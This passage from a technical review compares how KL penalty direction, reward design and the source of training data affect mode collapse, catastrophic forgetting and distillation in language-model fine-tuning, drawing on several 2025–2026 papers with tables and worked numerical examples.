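Putting this into the tilted distribution cancels π0(y), so all the good responses have the same probability at the optimum. In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 1.20. The optimum changes from (0.095, 0.528, 0.352, 0.024) to (0.081, 0.449, 0.449, 0.020).

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. The runs used β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was more likely before training. With MARA, the model in many runs gave both numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format.

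This test is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a policy that matched it would still give some 2s unless they were extremely rare at the start. The runs that settled on 2 fit the theory even less well, because the target never reverses which answer is more common. Something in the optimisation must have moved these runs away from their target, as happens to B and C when training uses the reward alone.

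GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. They scored the results with a second reward model that had played no part in training, and counted how many distinct kinds of response each method gave:

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar policy-gradient method) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
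| MARA, penalty KL(π \|\| π0) | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, penalty KL(π0 \|\| π) | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors of the counts are about 0.25, so only the last row differs clearly from the others. GRPO had hardly reduced this count. Variety of meaning, measured separately, was slightly lower after every kind of training, including MARA.

In drug discovery, MARA increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules that a chemical language model found within a fixed budget. The gains were about 4% on two tasks and 11 to 12% at a stricter threshold, where the results varied more between runs. MARA did not clearly improve a broader measure of how different the molecules' structures were.

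Giving all good responses equal probability may be a poor aim for long texts. Most texts that a checker would accept are awkward, such as a working program padded with pointless comments, and MARA gives a response a higher reward the less likely it is under π0. In practice, the effect is limited because the policy rarely samples such texts and β is small. The filtered model avoids the problem altogether because it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses, so natural responses remain more likely than awkward ones.

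### Comparing the explanations

Which explanation applies depends largely on the kind of reward. With a learned reward model and a small β, the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues is a sufficient explanation, because the target is narrow and an accurate fit to it will lack variety whatever the divergence or optimiser.

With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, the tilted distribution gives every correct answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and the filtered model gives it a higher one still. A policy that matched either would solve at least as many problems as the reference model for any number of attempts, so the target cannot explain a drop in success over many attempts. Unpenalised GRPO, which had no target distribution to match, solved eleven fewer of the 200 Lean problems than its starting model did, so it must have lost them in some other way.

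The direction of the divergence can matter only if the policy does not match the target. On Lean the policies clearly did not match it, and α shifted the results as Kruszewski and colleagues predicted. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, and proposes a method that approximates forward KL over groups of sampled responses. According to that paper, reverse KL makes training reinforce the first high-reward solution it finds. But a policy gradient does the same without any KL term.

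Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. With their inverse scaling, the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse, and β balances the reward-proportional distribution against the reference model. Their explanation fits the collapse that Dymetman saw in a model that could represent its target, and the runs in which Qwen2.5-3B settled on a single number.

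Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether α matters because it changes the best policy a limited model can reach or because it changes the path that training takes. To help decide, they suggest starting training with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the path would matter. If the two models ended up alike, the limits of the model would be the likelier cause. Dymetman's runs that started from a moderate β are a small-scale version of this experiment, and in them the path mattered. Nobody has yet reported the result for a full-sized language model.

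## Forgetting and distillation: separating KL direction from the source of the data

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Experiments have found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning does. One might expect the opposite, because forward KL tends to cover all of a target's peaks and reverse KL tends to settle on some of them.

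Fine-tuning causes forgetting partly because forward KL covers the peaks of its target, and the target usually doesn't include the old skills. Suppose a model puts 75% of its probability on an old peak and 25% on a new one, and the fine-tuning data come only from the new peak. If the peaks don't overlap and the new one already has the right shape, the forward KL is −log(1 − w), where w is the weight on the old peak. It starts at 1.386 nats and reaches zero only when the old peak has no probability left. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives this result for mixtures of an old and a new component, and contrasts it with minimising reverse KL to a target that includes the old component, which preserves that component. But minimising forward KL to the same target would also preserve it.

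In a language model, old and new tasks usually also have different prompts. When they do, neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning on the new task computes any loss on the old prompts. Forgetting happens because all prompts share the same parameters, so the direction of KL alone is not enough to predict how much the model will forget.

### Forgetting and distance from the reference model

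In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For the language tasks, the reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, and both methods used the same prompts. The mathematics demonstrations for fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only responses with the correct final answer. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language model, and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

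The amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lost old skills as it gained the new one, most sharply in mathematics. On chemistry, supervised fine-tuning gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

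To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built an experiment small enough to run to convergence hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, counting any label of the right parity as correct. The network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different distributions over labels were fully correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded the right parity, while supervised fine-tuning copied an arbitrary labelling, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

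Across all the methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π0 || π), measured on the new task's inputs. A quadratic fit explained most of its variation:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0 \|\| π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π \|\| π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

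The two directions of KL predict forgetting almost equally well here. In the language models, the fit for KL(π0 || π) had an R² of 0.71.

To find the labelling that should cause the least forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for the always-correct distribution q with the lowest KL(π0 || q). This divergence is infinite for every such q, because π0 gives wrong labels some probability and q gives them none. If we compare only the terms for correct labels, the minimum is the filtered model, which keeps π0's proportions among them. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

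A supervised loss, which minimises forward KL, can therefore preserve old skills very well when its data come from a distribution close to the model's own.

### Does policy gradient find the closest solution?

*RL's Razor* proposes that, among all the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning is biased towards those closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem that policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL(π || π0). In the four-answer example, that policy is the filtered model, (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0), at 0.693 nats from π0. But exact gradient ascent on independent logits ends with a policy that always answers B, at 1.204 nats.

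The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible answers, and the reward is 1 or 0.
- The policies form an exponential family (a softmax over freely adjustable logits is one) and give every answer some probability.
- The family contains a policy that is always correct.
- Each round of training fits the policy exactly to its own correct samples, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

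The second and third assumptions conflict slightly, because a policy that gives every answer some probability can only approach perfect accuracy, but this matters little. The last assumption is the one that fails in the example. An exact fit would take the policy from p to the filtered model in one round. A gradient step moves in the same direction but stops well short, and the first step raises the ratio of B to C from 1.50 to 1.57. The next step moves towards the new policy's correct answers in their new ratio, so the drift towards B builds up. The fitting errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so their sum is infinite.

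Even a finite total error isn't enough. Suppose the first round overshoots to (0, 0.80, 0.20, 0), an error of 0.105 nats, and every later fit is exact. The policy is then always correct, so each later round fits it to itself and it stops changing. Nothing in the procedure refers back to π0, whereas a KL penalty does, which is why Dymetman could prove that the penalised optimum approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. A simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also contradicts the theorem's conclusion. GRPO trained a softmax policy with three correct outputs, and the probability eventually concentrated on the one the policy had preferred at the start.

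Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, and that this may prevent exact convergence. They still offer the theorem as an explanation for a bias towards nearby solutions. The four-answer example supports that weaker claim. The table gives KL(π0 || π) for policies that reach the same accuracy in different ways, starting from π0 and training the logits in small steps:

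| Method | At 88.8% correct | At 99.2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Policy gradient on reward alone | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Supervised, every demonstration is B | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Supervised, every demonstration is C | 0.93 | 3.0 |

An identity in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explains the differences. It splits KL(π0 || π) into the divergence that the change in accuracy requires and the divergence that comes from changing the proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. At 88.8% accuracy, the required part is 0.46 nats. Policy gradient adds 0.05 nats, while demonstrations that always give C add 0.47, because the model has to stop giving B, the correct answer it gave more often before training. The parity experiment produced the same ranking, with the ideal labelling best, reinforcement learning next and the arbitrary labellings worst.

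So policy gradient starts near the closest solution and drifts away from it as training continues. Most of the runs in these comparisons were probably too short for the drift to matter.

### Two peaks on a line

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar result but explained it differently. They trained two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. The target tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic on a given list of numbers. The supervised data were correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, normally with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They defined the drop as the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, which also included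 competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

The results for the larger models, in percentage points, were as follows. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
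| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the drop may be a loss of habits rather than knowledge. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests that it no longer answered in a normal form. Lost habits could also explain some of the drop in *RL's Razor*, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. At equal accuracy on the new task, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, so the supervised models had changed well beyond their answer format.

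Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of KL, using bell curves on a line. The target has a large peak at −3, which represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a small peak at 3.5, which represents the new task. They trained a policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

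With a single bell curve as the policy, forward KL lost 0.64 of the old peak and reverse KL lost 0.70, which agrees with the usual intuition that forward KL forgets less. The policy was then given two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL also moved probability from the old curve to the new one, and lost 0.12 of the old peak. A lower learning rate avoided this loss, but the policy then failed to learn the new peak. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was further from the spare curve.

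The spare curve affected the loss much more than the KL direction did. Under forward KL, it reduced the loss from 0.64 to 0.12, while switching direction with a single curve changed the loss by only 0.06.

The comparison also seems to change the target as well as the KL direction. The forward runs used samples from the new peak alone. The paper describes the new peak as the target of the reverse runs too, but a reverse KL to that peak alone would give a typical sample from the old peak a penalty of about 50 nats, and the policy would quickly stop producing such samples. The target was presumably the full mixture, as the paper's appendix states. If so, reverse KL kept the old peak partly because the target included it, as in the mixture analysis at the start of this section.

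Real reinforcement learning on a new task has no such target for the old prompts. The simulation shows how a model can learn something new by moving probability that it was not using for old skills, but it is weak evidence that language models keep those skills because of mode-seeking.

### The source of the data

Both teams also changed one part of the training method at a time. Their experiments point to the source of the samples.

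Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simplified version of REINFORCE learned from the policy's own samples. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, while the simplified REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores wrong ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, learned from fixed data. SimPO lowers the probability of wrong answers from an external model. The simplified REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. Learning from wrong answers therefore made little difference, while learning from the policy's own samples led to less forgetting and a smaller KL from the reference model at the same accuracy.

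When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO (β = 0), the gains and drops were about the same as with β = 0.05, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each response with others in a group. REINFORCE often learned less, which makes its low forgetting hard to interpret in some cases. With Llama on Countdown, for example, it gained 7.5 points, while GRPO gained 60.4. The clearest comparison is Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, where REINFORCE and supervised fine-tuning had similar gains of 11.9 and 10.4 points, but drops of −0.1 and 29.2.

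A further experiment kept the supervised loss and changed only the data. At the start of each epoch, the current model wrote new responses, the checker removed the wrong ones, and the model trained on the rest. With Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, accuracy was at least comparable to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with mild or no forgetting. Fully on-policy data may therefore be unnecessary, which matters because generating responses at every step takes a lot of compute. Supervised training on responses collected during a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

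This is the strongest evidence against the direction of KL as the cause of forgetting. Each epoch minimises a forward KL to the correct answers of the model as it was at the start of that epoch, yet the model keeps its old skills.

However, training on data from the initial model does not always prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the initial model's correct responses, the model forgot heavily. This is surprising because the target is again the filtered initial model, which caused the least forgetting in the parity experiment.

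The measured divergences suggest an explanation. On MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL(π0 || π) of 39.3 after this training and 4.1 after GRPO. If the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers stay the same, going from 50% to 99.99% accuracy produces a divergence of only 3.9 nats. If the reported figures are in nats per response, as their size suggests, nearly all of the 39.3 must come from changes in those relative probabilities. The ideal target helps only if the training set represents it well. This training set had at most five responses per prompt, so the model was probably memorising their wording and moving far from the filtered model. There is much less room for this when the outputs are ten digit labels.

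### How well KL predicts forgetting

The two papers agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, even without a KL penalty, and that on-policy data are the main reason. Both reject an explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed the reduced forgetting to how reinforcement learning weights good and bad responses. The two papers disagree about how closely forgetting follows the divergence from the reference model.

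Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π0 || π) and the drop, across the models, methods and tasks for which they measured both. The square of this is 0.27, though one should not compare that directly with Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71, which comes from a curved fit. Their figures for the two smaller models show where the relation breaks down:

| Model and target task | Own correct responses: drop | KL | Llama-70B responses: drop | KL | GRPO: drop | KL |
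|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

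GRPO has both the smallest drop and the smallest KL in every row. But in four of the six rows, the supervised method with the larger KL forgot less than the other. In these data, KL distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but does little to predict which supervised run will forget more.

A comparison across tasks is even worse. The Llama model moved by 70.6 when trained with GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while the Qwen model moved by 3.0 when trained on its own correct MMLU answers and lost 14 points.

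*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation between KL and forgetting in models learning new knowledge. On one dataset, higher KL per token correlated moderately with more forgetting. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six models, so the evidence is weak either way.

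Theory also gives a reason to expect exceptions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much reward a model can lose on an old task, and the bound depends on the KL between the old and new policies on text from that task. Both teams measured KL on the new task's text, which is also what a KL penalty controls. This has the practical advantage of not requiring the old data, but it limits forgetting only if the two kinds of text are close enough. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage the old skills.

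### On-policy distillation

The experiments on forgetting never change only the direction of KL, because that requires a target that can be compared with the model in both directions. A teacher model provides such a target, but a reward or a set of demonstrations doesn't.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and the teacher computes a probability for each token the student chose. The reward for token x_t, given the text so far, c_t, is

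A_t = log π_teacher(x_t | c_t) − log π(x_t | c_t)

The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Its average over tokens sampled from the student equals minus the reverse KL to the teacher's next-token distribution, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL. Suppose the teacher's distribution over the four answers is (0.05, 0.55, 0.35, 0.05) and the student starts at p. The rewards are −2.08 for A, +0.61 for B, +0.56 for C and −0.69 for D. Their average under p is −0.607, so the reverse KL is 0.607 nats.

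On-policy distillation uses no checker and gives every token its own reward, whereas GRPO gives a whole response one score. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this method matched models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with about a tenth of the compute. In the version the paper describes, each token's reward changes only the probability of that token, so the update doesn't account for how choosing a token affects the text that follows.

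Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that the student became too certain. On competition problems, the teacher's next-token entropy was at least 1 nat for 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. At many high-entropy positions, a solution could continue in several sensible ways.

They also simulated a student that learns from reverse-KL rewards over 80 possible tokens. The student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident and about 84 times when the teacher was uncertain. They interpret this as an unstable learning signal. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because an uncertain teacher's top tokens have similar probabilities and a small error can swap their order.

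The proposed remedy, EOPD, keeps the reverse KL everywhere and adds a forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. To save memory and avoid teaching the student the teacher's long tail of unlikely tokens, it computes the forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 1.4 percentage points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 for 1.7 billion and 5.1 for 4 billion. A plain entropy bonus kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student about as uncertain as EOPD did. However, its scores were mostly lower and it was further from the teacher at the uncertain positions, which suggests that the student needs to be uncertain between the same tokens as the teacher.

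The most useful results for separating direction from source are in their comparisons with other distillation methods. One of these, GKD, minimises forward KL on a mixture of text from the teacher and text from the student. The table gives the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy over eight attempts, in percent:

| Divergence | Share of text written by the student | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
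|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 64.5 | 35.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | 0.8 | 65.3 | 37.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Forward KL | 1.0 | 67.2 | 38.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Reverse KL | 1.0 | 67.8 | 39.1 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| EOPD | 1.0 | 68.7 | 41.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |

On MATH500, which has the most problems, replacing the teacher's text with the student's while keeping forward KL raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Switching to reverse KL then added 0.6 points. The two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each, so differences on them are weak evidence.

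We would expect this if the student is already fairly close to the teacher on most of the text the student generates, because the gradients of the two divergences nearly agree there, as Zucchet and Linderman showed. The direction should matter much more when the teacher has learned something the student hasn't.

### Learning new facts by self-distillation

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, the teacher starts as a copy of the student. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes the correct response. At each token of that response, the student learns to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution by minimising forward KL. After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's.

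The method softens the target of supervised fine-tuning. On tool use, at positions where the teacher gave the correct token a probability below 85%, its average probability for that token was 0.55. The student's average at those positions was 0.94 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.86 after self-distillation. The remaining probability went mostly to tokens such as "mass" in place of "weight".

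This training involves no sampling of text. Both directions of KL use the same correct responses and the same teacher procedure, so Zhu and colleagues could reverse the divergence and leave every other setting unchanged. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two tasks. The first was answering 400 questions about news from after the model's training, where the model was trained on reworded versions and tested on the originals. The second was tool use, in which the model already had some skill. The table also includes SDFT, a 2026 method that uses the same kind of teacher but trains on responses the student writes. Figures are percentages correct.

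| Training | Text used | New facts | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.50 | 34.02 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | correct responses | 36.75 | 60.83 |
| Self-distillation, forward KL | correct responses | 38.00 | 66.30 |
| Self-distillation, reverse KL | correct responses | 11.00 | 55.67 |
| SDFT, forward KL | student's responses | 10.25 | 55.67 |

The model trained with reverse KL barely learned the news. It still improved a lot on tool use, but scored about ten points lower than the model trained with forward KL.

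The reason is a factor of π(y) in the gradient. For forward KL, the average step in the logit of token y is

π_teacher(y) − π(y)

and for reverse KL it is

π(y) ( log(π_teacher(y)/π(y)) + KL(π || π_teacher) )

Suppose an answer begins with a name. The student gives that name a probability of 0.001, and the teacher, which can see the answer, gives it 0.9. If both put all their remaining probability on the same wrong name, the forward step for the right name is 0.899 and the reverse step is 0.009. If the student's probability is one in a million, the forward step is still about 0.9, but the reverse step falls to 0.000016. The logarithm in the reverse step grows as the token becomes rarer, but far too slowly to make up for the factor π(y).

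When training estimates reverse KL from samples, the same factor is the chance that the student produces the name, so a student that never writes it gets no reward for it. In the ablation, the student didn't have to write anything, but the factor still made the step tiny. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the supervised gradient by the same probability, also failed to teach facts.

SDFT struggles for a different reason. Zhu and colleagues ran it with forward KL, but it compares the two models only on text generated by the student. If the student starts with the wrong name, the teacher's predictions for the rest of the answer are conditioned on that mistake, and the student gets little training on continuing from the right name. To learn the news, the model needed both forward KL and text that contained the facts. The comparison with SDFT is less controlled than the comparison between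 KL directions, but tuning SDFT's learning rate helped only marginally.

Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for reverse KL as for forward KL. Since the reverse gradient is much smaller on unfamiliar tokens, a higher rate or longer training might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one model, and the difference on tool use is about ten of the 97 test questions.

The ablation reports only new-task accuracy, so it doesn't show whether reverse KL would have forgotten less. For the other methods, Zhu and colleagues measured the average score on five general benchmarks after training on the news. It was 64.4 for the original model, 57.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 57.9 after self-distillation with forward KL and 59.7 after SDFT. SDFT preserved the most general ability but learned the least from the news. When they added a penalty of KL(π0 || π) to supervised fine-tuning,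 the model scored well below ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts at any weight of 0.3 or more. A model can stay close to the reference model with little loss when it can already produce a good answer, but it needs an outside source for a fact it has never seen.
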